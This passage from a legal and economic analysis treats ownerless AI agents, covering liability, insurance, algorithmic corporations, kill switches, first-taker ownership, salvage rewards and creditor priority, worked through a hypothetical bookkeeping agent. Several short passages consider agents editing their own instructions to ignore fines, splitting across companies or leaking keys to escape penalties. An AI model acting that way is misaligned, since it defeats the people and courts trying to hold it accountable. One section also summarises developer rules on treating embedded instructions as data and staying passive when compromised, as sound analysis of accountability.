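Part of their interest is in making agents more careful, but liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell formalised. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a 10% chance of causing a $400,000 loss, and a $12,000 check would prevent it. The check is worth buying because it avoids an expected loss of $40,000. But an agent with only $90,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $9,000, so it would skip the check if it considered only its own money. It would need more than $120,000 at risk to make the check worth buying.

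This reasoning depends on the agent caring about money. Pearson expects most agents will, because any agent that wants to keep running has to buy computing. But an agent might edit its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, or come to see a fine as the price of doing something harmful. Pearson also worries that the agents that most want money would end up with the most of it, and therefore the most power.

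Compensation works whatever the agent's motives, as long as the money exists and a court can get it. Requiring an agent to hold capital is therefore better suited to compensating people it has already harmed than to preventing the harm. But money can't adequately compensate for some harms. Pearson gives the example of an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again.

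Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", in which an agent's registered capital or insurance would be available to pay for damage. They find a precedent in Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to trade with, and limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund.

If the bookkeeping agent's owner had been required to deposit $40,000 with a registrar to compensate injured strangers, the stranger would now recover in full. The $40,000 left in the wallet after the lender's claim would go towards debts of $110,000 instead of $150,000, so the host, customers and supplier would receive 36% of what they are owed instead of 27%. However, the owner would have had $40,000 tied up from the start. Pearson notes that setting requirements too high pushes activity towards less regulated places, as an 80% capital requirement would do to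 banks.

Insurance needs much less money up front. If one agent in 50 caused a $40,000 loss each year, a fair premium would be $800 a year plus the insurer's costs. Pearson sees three difficulties:

- The insured identity may not be the thing that acts, so an agent could abandon it after a claim.
- Premiums track risk only if an agent's record follows it, and an agent might shed a bad record.
- Insured agents, like insured people, may take less care.

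If the owner vanishes, the agent's insurance policy may lapse when the bank card that pays for it expires. The insurer would have to tell the registrar, and the registrar would have to suspend the agent's registration until somebody renewed the cover.

Pearson finds a paradox in requiring capital from agents that have never had an owner. To pay for its registration, such an agent must already have earned money outside the system or borrowed it. The bookkeeping agent avoids the paradox because its owner could have posted the deposit before launching it. For agents that lose their owners later, the best time to collect the deposit is before the owner is gone.

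### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act legally counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate.

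Arbel and colleagues want to trace each act to an identifiable human and to distinguish one AI actor from another, so that a penalty falls on the right one. AIs copy, merge and vanish too easily for a court to tell them apart by looking at the software. Arbel and colleagues instead expect AIs to sort themselves, because an AI manager that can lose the company's money and computing resources has a reason to share power only with AIs that pursue the same goals. They expect A-corps that share power carelessly to run out of money and close.

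For the bookkeeping agent, the main advantage of an A-corp would be that the company itself would own the $90,000 and owe the $200,000. If the owner died, the shares would pass to the heirs and the company would carry on. A customer who signed up a month later would have a contract with the company, whereas under present law it is doubtful that they would have a contract with anyone.

The plan still relies on an identifiable human owner. If the owner dies without known heirs, the AI manager keeps the certificate and can go on signing contracts. The registrar could cancel any certificate that the listed owner fails to confirm each year. Later contracts would then not legally count as the company's acts, although a wallet could still send cryptocurrency.

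Pearson adds that an agent might operate through many such companies, so that penalising one has little effect, or leak its key so that a signature no longer identifies anyone. Arbel and colleagues answer that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries, because that would disrupt its business. Pearson doubts that splitting up would be as disruptive for an untethered agent, which may have little internal organisation.

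Argentina's bill has some of the same features. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three scholars approve of making an automated company answer with its assets for the harm its agents cause, but object that the bill has no agent registry, digital keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. A victim with a good claim might therefore never learn which company to sue.

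### Refusing to deal

Claimants and other counterparties can influence the agent without a court by refusing to do business with it. The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service as a project on 10 November 2026 to help people verify who is behind an agent, as domain names and security certificates do for websites. Lopez sees a gap in the usual plan of tracing an agent to its human, asks what happens when an agent no longer belongs to anyone, and calls for an AI credit system.

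An agent without an owner can have a credit record if it has a stable identity and people report how it has dealt with them. A supplier could look up whether the bookkeeping agent pays its invoices and ask for cash in advance if it doesn't. AI Frontiers proposes a related source of information, "model deployment cards", which would document how models behave once people are using them.

This lets each counterparty set the terms of its own dealings without directing the agent, and a firm that refuses to sell to the agent has no say over anyone else's contract. It is a good way to limit new debts, but it can harm existing creditors. If the record listed the owner as missing, the host and the data supplier might both demand cash at once, customers might leave, and the $30,000 buyer would have nothing to buy. Insolvency law uses a stay, a freeze on individual collection, partly to prevent such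 runs. A credit system would need a similar pause while a court determined what the agent owed.

Broughel suggests that computing and payment firms collect a small fee on each agent transaction to make large-scale automated abuse expensive. The fee is not meant as compensation, but it could also pay victims of agents whose wallets are empty or unreachable, much as an industry levy protects the customers of failed British energy suppliers.

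### Making the agent stop

An agent with no principal could also stop acting, or avoid any action that creates new commitments. Claimants then could not misuse it, strangers could not persuade it to make a payment, and its debts would stop growing.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that could support this, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Machine-readable legal instruments would govern the agent, and software would check its acts against them as it runs. A "legal kill switch" would end the agent's authority upon revocation.

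Revocation works when an owner changes their mind, but it is less help when the owner has died, because somebody else has to notice and have the power to revoke. A credential that expires unless the owner renews it would handle this better, since the agent's authority would end without anyone having to act. A one-week renewal period could shut down a bookkeeping service while its owner was in hospital, though with a one-year period the agent could run up a year of debts.

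AI developers already give their models some guidance on whose instructions to follow. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, including those in an email or a document, as information, not orders. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 editions, similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in files, web pages or tool output.

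Both companies also say how their models should act when someone has compromised the chain of command. If Claude has strong evidence of this, for example that someone has stolen its weights, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become "safely passive", without deceiving anyone, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. OpenAI asks for safe, passive behaviour in similar circumstances.

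Neither document directly addresses a principal who is merely absent, and the rules on compromise, which cover cases such as theft, don't clearly apply. Anthropic comes closest, saying that Claude may bring work to an orderly close or seek human attention if it notices that no human knows a process is still running. OpenAI wants long-running autonomous work to have a time limit, after which the model should stop unless somebody renews its permission.

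A model may also be unable to detect that the owner is missing, because the owner's standing instructions are the same the day after they die as the day before. Unless the script records when a human last signed in, the model will reasonably carry on.

These rules would also treat claimants differently from one another. A customer who chats with the agent about a missing receipt is probably a user in Anthropic's sense, and so a principal with less authority than the operator. The lender and the data supplier, who email the agent, are not principals. Customers would therefore keep a limited power to give instructions about their own accounts, which is more than a ship's creditors get. Agents may not follow such rules when a determined stranger writes to them.

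### What stopping would cost

An immediate stop would prevent the $30,000 sale and leave 100 customers with $160 each and unfinished books. When a ship is arrested, the officer keeps it afloat until the sale. An agent could similarly be put in a holding mode, in which it would finish work that customers had already paid for, keep its records and pay only the bills needed to stay running. It would take no new customers and borrow nothing.

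An agent in holding mode can still make mistakes that harm strangers. Suppose that finding the buyer takes two months, with a one-in-ten chance of another $40,000 error. The expected harm is $4,000, far less than the $30,000 the sale would bring in. But the creditors would gain from the sale, while the new victim would be one more claimant on the proceeds. A court should require insurance or a deposit to cover those two months before keeping the agent running, and should immediately stop an agent that is already doing serious harm.

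If the wallet's only key is in sealed hardware and the builder left no other way to reach the money, the case for stopping the agent is much weaker. Stopping it would leave the $90,000 locked up, and no court judgment could release it. If the agent kept to its existing obligations, it could spend $24,000 finishing the books and put the other $66,000 towards the $100,000 it owes the lender, the host and the supplier. The stranger would get nothing unless the agent's instructions allowed it to pay for its own mistakes, so builders who use sealed wallets should include that permission from the start.

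## The case for letting the first taker own the agent

Courts, trustees and liquidators may have the right to control a sealed or hidden agent but no way into it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) proposes that an agent nobody can trace to an owner should belong to the first person who takes control of it. Other writers fear that a stranger might seize an ownerless agent, but Fagan wants the law to encourage this because the agent would then have somebody to maintain it, pay tax on its income and answer for the harm it causes.

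Fagan worries mainly about tax. An automated newsletter could go on collecting subscriptions and paying its own bills after every record of its owner had disappeared, and the tax authority would have nobody to bill. Since an untaxed service can undercut taxed ones, owners would have a reason to lose their agents on purpose. Tyler Cowen raised the problem in 2023 and suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. Fagan replies that two old rules of property law can supply an owner.

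### Agents with a known creator

Under the rule of accession, a new thing belongs to whoever owns the existing thing most closely connected to it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and soil that a river gradually leaves on its bank belongs to the owner of the bank. Merrill explains in *Accession and Original Ownership* that owners acquire property this way without doing anything, and that accession is usually more efficient than a race to take possession, at least where property rights are secure.

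Fagan applies the rule to an imaginary company, Parent, whose agent searches patent records for gaps between existing inventions. Parent tells the agent to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the agent sets up its own company and sells diagnostic software based on discoveries it has not reported. Fagan would give the new company and all its profits to Parent. The new business could not exist without Parent's agent, and developers would invest less if they could lose what their agents created. Fagan rejects splitting the profits for the same reason. A court could also hold Parent strictly liable (liable without fault) for harm the new business caused.

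Accession would assign the bookkeeping agent to its vanished owner. If the owner left heirs, the result is much the same as under present law. If the owner was a company that has since dissolved, Fagan treats the agent as untraceable and free for anyone to claim, whereas in England it would pass to the Crown.

### Agents that nobody can trace

An agent may become untraceable by accident, because another agent created it and left no record, or because its creator deliberately hid the connection. Fagan thinks the law can take a lost agent from its creator without discouraging anyone from building agents. Suppose an agent is worth $100 and costs $91 to build. A creator who expected a 10% chance of losing it would value it at $90 and wouldn't build it, but Fagan assumes that careless creators don't expect to lose their agents. The assumption is weaker when an owner dies, because every owner can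 foresee death, but an owner who foresees it can also name an heir and leave them the key.

Ownership then depends on where the agent runs. An agent on a private server that outsiders cannot reach almost certainly came from inside the firm, so Fagan would give it to the server's owner. Cloud companies get no such right, because a company like Amazon rents computing to anyone, did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anybody else to improve it. An untraceable agent in the cloud is therefore like a wild animal on open land, and it goes to the first person to gain decrypted access, meaning working control of its code. The bookkeeping agent's host also rents out machines, so it would own the agent only if it gained that access first.

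In *Pierson v Post* (1805), the best-known case on first possession, Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with hounds across waste ground when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed it and carried it off. New York's Supreme Court of Judicature held that the fox belonged to Pierson. The court said that mortally wounding or trapping an animal could be enough to own it but chasing it was not, because a looser rule would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Justice Livingston dissented, asking who would keep hounds and ride out at dawn if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the last moment.

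Decrypted access suits the majority's reasoning because a person either controls the code or doesn't, and a court can check. But Livingston's objection applies here too. One team might spend six months finding a flaw in an agent's security, and a rival could copy the method and get in an hour earlier. Fagan leaves room for a rule that would protect a team in hot pursuit, though that would make the law somewhat less certain.

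Fagan also gives practical reasons for the rule. It puts somebody in charge quickly, and an owner has a reason to repair the agent, expand its business and register it for tax. The first taker needn't be the best person to run the agent. A specialist in breaking into abandoned agents could sell the bookkeeping agent to an accountancy firm, just as the winner of a land race can sell to a better farmer.

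Cloud contracts and American computer-crime law forbid breaking into other people's accounts. Fagan raises this obstacle only in a footnote and says the rules could change to permit the capture of untraceable AI. Such an exception would be difficult to write, because somebody trying to get into an agent often cannot know beforehand whether its owner is dead, in hospital or not answering email. The exception would need a public step to establish that the agent is ownerless before anyone attacks it.

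### Races, bounties and the state

Fagan admits that races waste effort. In the Oklahoma land rush, anyone who reached a plot second had made the trip for nothing. But a rider who knows that a rival is faster will stay at home. Fagan considers a race worthwhile as long as the benefit of getting property under control outweighs the effort spent competing for it.

The bookkeeping agent might fail that test. Suppose three equally skilled teams each have a one-in-three chance of winning the $90,000 in its wallet. Each could sensibly spend up to $30,000 trying, so together they might spend $90,000. Moving the money to a new owner creates no value. The benefit comes from rescuing the service, which the buyer values at $30,000, and perhaps from finishing the customers' accounts.

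First-come rules can also lose support as the property at stake becomes more valuable. Fagan notes that internet domain names originally went to whoever registered them first. Speculators then registered the names of famous brands and offered to sell them back at high prices. American courts sided with the trademark owners, and Congress confirmed the change in 1999. Fagan uses this history to show how accession can spread, but it also suggests that if untraceable agents came to hold large sums, their former owners and creditors would press for the same change.

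Some agents would be worth too little to attract anyone. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever takes control of these. The same system would apply to malicious agents, such as ones that run phishing scams and disguise themselves as ordinary traffic. The first person to capture or eliminate such an agent would receive the bounty. Government teams could also compete, but they would not be paid if they won. Hu and Fangting expect markets of this kind to emerge, because wild-animal law already gives ownerless creatures to their captors.

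Fagan rejects making the state the default owner because it would have no control until somebody got into the agent, and without rivals its officials would have little reason to hurry. Fagan makes an exception where the government is the best user, as it might be for an automated service that prepares simple tax returns. But the argument against state ownership is weaker than it looks, because the owner doesn't have to be the one who gets into the agent. The Crown could own the bookkeeping agent and pay a bounty to whoever got into it, which would keep the competition and leave the $90,000 available for the people with claims.

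### The debts the agent already has

Fagan wants an owner who "can assume liability", but the article is mostly about future accidents and taxes. It discusses successor liability only for agents with a known creator. That doctrine can make a business take on the liabilities of the one it replaced. The article doesn't settle whether someone who captures an untraceable agent must pay what the agent already owes.

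Whether the taker inherits the old debts matters more to the bookkeeping agent's claimants than anything else in the proposal. If the taker owns the agent free of those debts, the taker gains $90,000 and can sell the service for another $30,000, while claims of $200,000 go unpaid. The taker might finish the customers' books to keep their business, but wouldn't have to. A buyer at a court's ship auction also escapes the old debts, but the claimants share the price the buyer pays, whereas a first taker pays them nothing.

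If the taker must instead pay all the old debts, they would lose $80,000 even after counting the wallet and the sale. Nobody would want the agent on those terms unless a bounty covered the loss and the cost of getting in. Whoever paid the bounty would in effect be paying the agent's creditors.

Debt-free ownership would also affect people before the owner disappeared. If the lender thought there was a 2% chance each year that the owner would vanish and a stranger would empty the wallet, it would need about $1,000 a year in extra interest on its $50,000 loan. Fagan defends accession because creators need some assurance that they will keep what they invest in. Lenders and customers who pay in advance need a similar assurance.

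The original owner would have the best chance of taking the agent first. An owner who owed $200,000 and still had the key could disappear, retake the agent under another name and keep the $90,000. Fagan wants to stop people from avoiding tax by hiding their connection to an agent, but letting the first taker own it free of its debts would give them another reason to hide.

### Ownership up to the value of the agent

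A compromise would be to let the taker own the agent but owe its old debts only up to the value of what they took. Someone who took an agent with $300,000 in its wallet and $200,000 of debts would pay the debts and keep $100,000. This works well for a solvent agent with no heirs, since the creditors are paid in full and the taker gets only what the absent owner would have had.

First-taker ownership gives nobody a reason to rescue the bookkeeping agent, because its debts would use up the whole $90,000. The captor would also control the agent's records, which may be the only full list of whom it owes. Each unpaid invoice the captor deleted would save them its full amount. A captor would have to give a court a copy of the records before touching anything else, and proving that the copy was complete would be hard.

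### A reward instead of ownership

The law of salvage pays people for rescuing property without making them its owners. The Fourth Circuit's *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Ins. Co.* (1992) compares it with finders-keepers. The case concerned the steamship Central America, which sank off the American coast in 1857 with about 425 people and $1,219,189 in commercial gold. Insurers in New York and London paid the gold's owners and so became its owners. They hired an inventor to retrieve the gold with a submarine boat in exchange for 75% of it, but nobody could find the wreck, which lay more than 8,000 feet down.

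Columbus-America, a salvage group, found the ship in the late 1980s and began raising the gold with a robot it had designed. The trial judge held that the insurers had abandoned the gold and gave all of it to the group. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that owners do not abandon lost property just by failing to look for it for 130 years. Anyone claiming the property needs clear and convincing evidence of abandonment, such as an express statement by the owners that they have given it up. The court sent the case back for a salvage reward, and the judge awarded the group 90% of the recovered gold.

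The Fourth Circuit preferred salvage partly because finders win everything or nothing, which gives them reason to work in secret and hide their recoveries from earlier owners. Salvors have less to hide because they can expect payment even if an owner appears. Evidence was in danger in this case, since a would-be salvor had stolen one insurer's entire file on the ship.

Suppose nobody else can open the bookkeeping agent's wallet, no buyer appears, and a court would pay a salvor 20% of what they recover. The table leaves out the cost of opening the wallet.

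| Rule | What the taker would gain | What the claimants would get |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership free of old debts | $90,000 | Nothing |
| Ownership with all old debts | A loss of $110,000, so nobody tries | Nothing while the wallet stays shut |
| Ownership with debts up to the agent's value | Nothing, so nobody tries | Nothing while the wallet stays shut |
| A 20% salvage reward | $18,000 | $72,000 |

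After the lender took $50,000, the other claimants would share $22,000, or about 15% of their claims. They would have received 27% if an officeholder could have opened the wallet without help, so a court should pay a reward only when it needs the help. Salvage law has a suitable test, which requires the property to be in some kind of danger. An agent whose money is out of reach and whose host is about to cut it off would probably pass, but one that is paying its bills while its owner is on holiday would not.

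Courts set the reward according to the salvor's work and skill, the equipment put at risk, the danger to the salvor and the property, and the value saved. *Criteria for fixing the reward*, an article of the international salvage convention as it applies in Britain, adds that the reward should encourage salvage. Years of work in deep water earned a 90% award, but using a password that had leaked online should earn very little. The convention's *Text of Convention* ordinarily gives no payment to a salvor who achieves nothing useful, so the losers of a race to take an agent would still bear their own costs.

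A court can reduce the racing by giving one team the exclusive right to work on a wreck. Columbus-America obtained such an order in 1987 and then spent two years on the wrong ship. An agent with a known wallet address would make this mistake less likely, but a slow team could still keep better ones out, so the right should expire. A court can also attach conditions to a salvage reward, as NOAA, the American ocean agency, notes in its account of the Titanic litigation. A judge could require the bookkeeping agent's salvor to keep the service running until the customers' books were done.

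### Giving claimants time to appear

Lost-property rules offer a way to find out who has a claim. Fagan contrasts a $20 bill on a restaurant floor, which the finder generally keeps, with a wallet left behind by a customer, which the restaurant holds for a reasonable time and may come to own if nobody returns. Fagan thinks an untraceable agent is more like the loose bill, since its owner cannot easily come back for it. But the bookkeeping agent's customers and suppliers know where to find it. They can come forward more easily than its owner, and a waiting period would protect them even if the owner never returned.

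Hu and Fangting's fictional standard for agents on a blockchain uses a similar sequence. After the owner dies, the named heir has a fixed period to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership under agreed rules. The sequence protects heirs but gives creditors no separate chance to file claims.

The sunken-gold litigation shows what public notice might involve. When another company resumed work on the wreck of the *Central America* in 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered it to publish a notice for four successive weeks and gave anyone with an interest 30 days after the last one to file a claim. The company later asked to own what it had recovered. In *Recovery Limited Partnership v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessel* (2015), the court refused, partly because it would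 be unfair for the company to exclude rivals from the wreck as a salvor and then keep the treasure as a finder.

The bookkeeping agent could give better notice than a newspaper, because it has its customers' and suppliers' addresses and could write to them all in a day. The notice would be much less likely to reach an injured stranger who didn't know that an agent had caused the loss. A two-month delay would also lose some of the speed that Fagan values, although the taker could look after the agent in the meantime without spending its money.

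If the notice period ended with no claims, there would be little reason to limit the first taker to a reward. A salvor normally receives the full value of property that no owner claims, so an abandoned newsletter with no debts would go to its first taker under either a salvage rule or a first-taker rule.

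## How competing claims would be ranked

The bookkeeping agent's wallet holds $90,000 and its debts total $200,000, so some claimants will lose money no matter who gains access to the wallet. The legal order of payment determines which ones. Claimants may also disagree about what the agent should do next, so it matters whether the claimant with first priority for payment should also have first priority in decisions.

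### Why some claims come first

Insolvency law sorts claims into three broad groups. Secured creditors collect first from a particular asset, so they can lend more cheaply. Preferential claims have no asset behind them, but a legislature has moved them ahead of ordinary claims, often because the people who hold them, such as employees owed wages, can't easily protect themselves by demanding collateral. Ordinary creditors share whatever is left in proportion to what they are owed.

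A fixed order also lets people estimate their risk before they give credit. The lender can look at the wallet, see that its claim comes first and set its interest rate accordingly. The data supplier can see that its claim comes later and ask for payment up front.

### The American and English lists

In the United States, secured creditors take the value of their collateral, and the Bankruptcy Code then lists ten kinds of priority claim. The costs of the case come near the top, so a host that kept the agent's machine running during the case would be paid for that service before anyone with an older bill. Employees come a little lower, with a cap of $17,150 each on unpaid wages. Households that paid in advance for goods or services they never received come further down, with a cap of $3,800 each. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable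 to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025) gives both figures for cases that begin on or after 1 April 2025. The caps are adjusted for inflation every three years, so these should last until 2028.

The priority protects individuals who paid for something for personal, family or household use. The bookkeeping customers are small businesses, so they would not qualify, even though each one's $600 is well under the $3,800 cap. If the agent had kept household accounts, the customers would get all of the $40,000 left after the lender's claim. They would recover two-thirds of their money, $24,000 more in total than under a pro rata division, and the host, the supplier and the injured stranger would get nothing.

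The last item on the American list, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin sets it out, covers people killed or injured by a drunk driver or boat operator. It is the only priority on the list for accident victims. The stranger, who lost money through a bookkeeping error, would rank as an ordinary creditor.

In English law, a fixed charge is security over a specific asset that the borrower cannot freely dispose of. A floating charge is security over a changing pool of assets, such as stock or cash, that the borrower can keep using. In a table by the law firm CMS, fixed charges rank first, then the costs of the insolvency, then preferential creditors. These include employees, but only for the first £800 of unpaid wages, plus some holiday pay and pension contributions, according to The Gazette's *Who gets paid first when a company goes into liquidation?* The tax authority comes just behind them for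 VAT and payroll taxes that the company collected on its behalf. An agent that had charged VAT for years without paying it over would therefore leave a tax debt that ranked ahead of the claims of its customers, suppliers and victims.

The "prescribed part" comes next. This is a share of the floating-charge assets that the law sets aside for ordinary creditors, up to £800,000 according to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025). Floating-charge holders are paid after that, and ordinary creditors share the remainder. An English court would probably treat the lender's charge over a wallet that the agent spends from every day as floating. If the wallet held $90,000, the prescribed part would make no difference, because the lender could collect in full and leave $40,000 for the others. If it held only $50,000, ordinary creditors would receive only the prescribed part. The English ranking gives no general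 priority to customers who pay in advance.

### The order for ships

An American court that sells a ship pays its own costs first. The crew's wages usually come next, followed by any salvage reward, claims for collisions and injuries, the registered mortgage on the ship and, last, bills for fuel and repairs. Marshall (1960), in *Maritime Lien Priority*, set out this order but warned that courts varied it. The US Code's *Court sales to enforce preferred mortgage liens and maritime liens* still places the mortgage behind court costs and a favoured group of claims. On most foreign ships, the mortgage also ranks behind the claims of anyone who supplied the ship in the United States.

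Within a class of maritime claims, the latest often comes first, whereas on land an earlier mortgage normally beats a later one. The reason is that a ship without fuel in a distant port is worth little to the people who have already lent money on it. The supplier of its last load of coal gets it home and preserves the value that the earlier claimants hope to share. The US Supreme Court said in *The John G. Stevens* (1898) that everyone with an interest in a ship benefits from keeping it fit to sail. Few suppliers would give credit to a heavily indebted ship if all its older debts ranked ahead of theirs.

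Under a second justification that Marshall describes, someone with a claim against a ship is a kind of part owner and takes the risk of what happens to it afterwards. An early claimant could have arrested the ship but chose to let it sail. Marshall doubts that either theory explains the whole ranking. Ships' barbers and bartenders count as crew and enjoy the same high rank, though they do little to bring a ship home safely, and a person whom the ship has injured hasn't helped to preserve it. The courts had trouble ranking such claims in *The Frank G. Fowler*, where one ship caused two collisions. A trial judge preferred the later victim, but an appeal judge reversed because the second collision had damaged the ship instead of benefiting it.

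The argument from benefit does apply to an ownerless agent. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's owner vanished in January and the host kept the machine running on credit through February and March. Without those two months, the buyer would have no service to pay $30,000 for, so the host has a good case for recovering its February and March bills before its January bill and the data supplier's old invoices. If those two bills ranked equally with the older debts, the host would do better to cut the agent off in January.

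A rule that ranked new debts first would need limits. Once the owner has gone, nobody is there to refuse unnecessary services, and a supplier who knew the rule could run up new debts at the older creditors' expense. The rule would also make a forged invoice more valuable if it carried a recent date. Priority could be limited to the minimum cost of keeping the agent running, from the day its owner disappeared until a court took over.

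### When the money belongs to the customers

These lists apply only to what the debtor owns, so they exclude any money it holds on trust for customers. Courts in two countries have reached opposite conclusions about whether customers of a failed cryptocurrency business still owned what they had deposited.

Celsius, an American company that paid customers for the use of their cryptocurrency, filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. About 600,000 accounts in its "Earn" programme held coins worth some $4.2 billion. In January 2023 Chief Judge Martin Glenn of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled, in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets*, that the coins belonged to Celsius and the customers were therefore ordinary creditors. They had clicked to accept terms granting the company "all right and title" to the coins, along with the right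 to lend, sell or pledge them as it liked.

Many customers objected that the same terms repeatedly called their deposits loans. The judge answered that this wouldn't help them, because somebody who lends money without security is also an ordinary creditor. Others relied on public statements by the chief executive, but nobody had put these in evidence, and the judge thought the contract was clear without them. The ruling left customers free to argue later that Celsius had deceived them into signing up. The judge also noted that if only some customers proved ownership, they would hope to recover everything while most of the others might get very little.

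Cryptopia was a New Zealand exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. Hackers stole coins worth about NZ$30 million in January 2019, and the exchange went into liquidation that May with about NZ$170 million of coins left. More than 800,000 account holders and some 37 other creditors had competing claims to these coins. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in Liquidation)* (2020), Justice Gendall of the High Court of New Zealand ruled that Cryptopia had held each cryptocurrency on trust for the customers who had deposited it.

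Cryptopia's terms had mentioned a trust since August 2018, but the judge found that the trusts were older. Cryptopia had never listed the customers' coins as assets in its accounts or traded them for its own benefit, and its website had told customers that the coins were theirs. Pooling many customers' coins in the same wallets did not change this. The other creditors were left with about NZ$5.4 million to meet claims of NZ$12.7 million, so creditors without accounts would recover less than half. Their lawyer estimated that they would have recovered more than 85% if the coins had been shared among all creditors. The judge noted these figures but said they had no bearing on who owned the coins.

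Judge Glenn decided the Celsius case on the contract alone, because its terms plainly transferred ownership. Cryptopia had dealt with its customers for years under much vaguer terms, so Justice Gendall also looked at the company's accounts and what it had told customers. Keeping customers' property separate may not be enough to create a trust, since Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the exchange Quoine had not created one merely by doing so.

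On either approach, the bookkeeping customers would probably lose. They paid for a service and never expected the money back, and the owner was free to spend it on computing and data. An owner who wanted to protect them could say in the contract that each $600 remains the customer's until the agent earns it, keep the money in a separate wallet and withdraw $50 a month as the work is done. The business would then have less cash to run on and might have to charge more or borrow.

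### Four ways to divide $90,000

In the table below, the ship order ranks the lender as a mortgage holder and the customers with the suppliers, since ship cases have no close equivalent to customers who pay for a year of bookkeeping in advance. The trust column assumes that the customers' $60,000 is still in the wallet. No column includes the cost of the case.

| Claimant | Claim | Secured first, then pro rata | Ship order | Customer money on trust | Flat pro rata |
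|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $22,500 |
| Customers | $60,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $27,000 |
| Computing host | $20,000 | $5,333 | $0 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Data supplier | $30,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $13,500 |
| Injured stranger | $40,000 | $10,667 | $40,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

The customers receive between nothing and their full $60,000, although the wallet and the debts are the same in every column. A flat division gives everyone 45% of what they are owed. This is the best result for the host and the supplier, but the lender would have lent on different terms, or not at all, if it had expected to share its security.

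If the case cost $30,000, the unsecured claimants' recovery under the first order would fall from 26.7% to 6.7%. Under the ship order, where costs are paid first, the lender would bear the full cost and receive $20,000.

Under the ship order, the lender recovers in full partly by luck. If the stranger had lost $70,000 instead of $40,000, the lender would have received only $20,000, so a lender under this order would have good reason to ask before lending whether the agent is insured.

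### Claimants who never chose to deal with the agent

The injured stranger does very well under the ship order and badly under the others. There is a strong argument for ranking such people above ordinary creditors. The lender took security and charged interest, and the host and the supplier could have asked for cash in advance. The customers had less bargaining power, but each could have chosen another bookkeeper or paid month by month. The stranger could do none of this and had probably never heard of the agent, yet would share the business's losses under an ordinary ranking.

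In *The John G. Stevens*, the Supreme Court ranked a collision claim against a steam tug ahead of an earlier claim for coal. In March 1886 the tug was towing a schooner through the port of New York and carelessly let it collide with another vessel. The schooner's owners won more than $15,000 in damages. Merchants who had supplied the tug with coal before the collision had a claim for $218.07, including costs. The tug sold for so little that the coal bill alone would have used up the proceeds, and the trial court paid the merchants first. The Supreme Court put the collision claim first because it reasoned that anyone with an earlier claim on the tug was in effect a part owner, whose share was liable for the harm the tug did.

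Marshall is not persuaded by the usual reasons for this rule. One old textbook said that it encourages careful navigation, but Marshall doubts that penalising a coal merchant makes anyone steer better, and suspects that judges simply feel more sympathy for accident victims than for suppliers, who are often richer. The doubt about deterrence is fair for a merchant who sells one load of coal, but weaker for the bookkeeping agent's lender, who could make insurance a condition of the loan. If a fair premium is around $800 a year, a lender with $50,000 at risk would probably insist on insurance.

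The rule also has to define who counts as a victim. The schooner's owners weren't strangers to the tug, since it was towing their vessel, but the court still treated their claim as one for wrongdoing. The bookkeeping customers might likewise argue that the agent was negligent in failing to finish their books. If all 100 succeeded, they and the stranger would have $100,000 of claims ahead of the lender, who would receive nothing from a $90,000 wallet. Priority for victims of an ownerless agent should therefore depend on whether the claimant chose to deal with it, not on whether the claim is for negligence.

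Even with that limit, a very large claim could leave nothing for anyone else. An agent that caused a $400,000 loss would owe its entire wallet to one victim, and lenders who feared this would charge more or refuse to lend. The law could instead rank strangers behind secured lenders but ahead of other creditors. With $90,000 in the wallet, the lender would receive $50,000 and the stranger $40,000, as under the ship order. With only $70,000, the stranger would receive $20,000 under this rule, compared with $40,000 under the ship order.

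Either way, the 100 customers would get nothing, which is hard to defend when most of them, like the stranger, could not have checked the agent's finances. If the first half of the stranger's loss ranked just behind the lender and the other half ranked as an ordinary claim, the stranger would receive about $23,100 and the customers about $9,200, compared with $10,667 and $16,000 when they all share pro rata. This split seems more reasonable, though no principle makes one half the right fraction. A compulsory deposit for victims would avoid the choice between the stranger and the customers.

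### Voting by value and by head

Claimants can divide money in any proportion, but they can't sell 40% of a service and keep the other 60% running, so if they disagree, some won't get the decision they want. Chapter 11 deals with this by grouping creditors with similar claims into classes and letting each class vote on a plan. Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, a class accepts if the creditors in favour hold at least two-thirds of the claims by value and more than half by number, counting only the claims of creditors who vote.

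The bookkeeping agent's unsecured claims add up to $150,000:

| Claimant | Number of claims | Share by number | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 97.1% | 40.0% |
| Injured stranger | 1 | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Data supplier | 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| Computing host | 1 | 1.0% | 13.3% |

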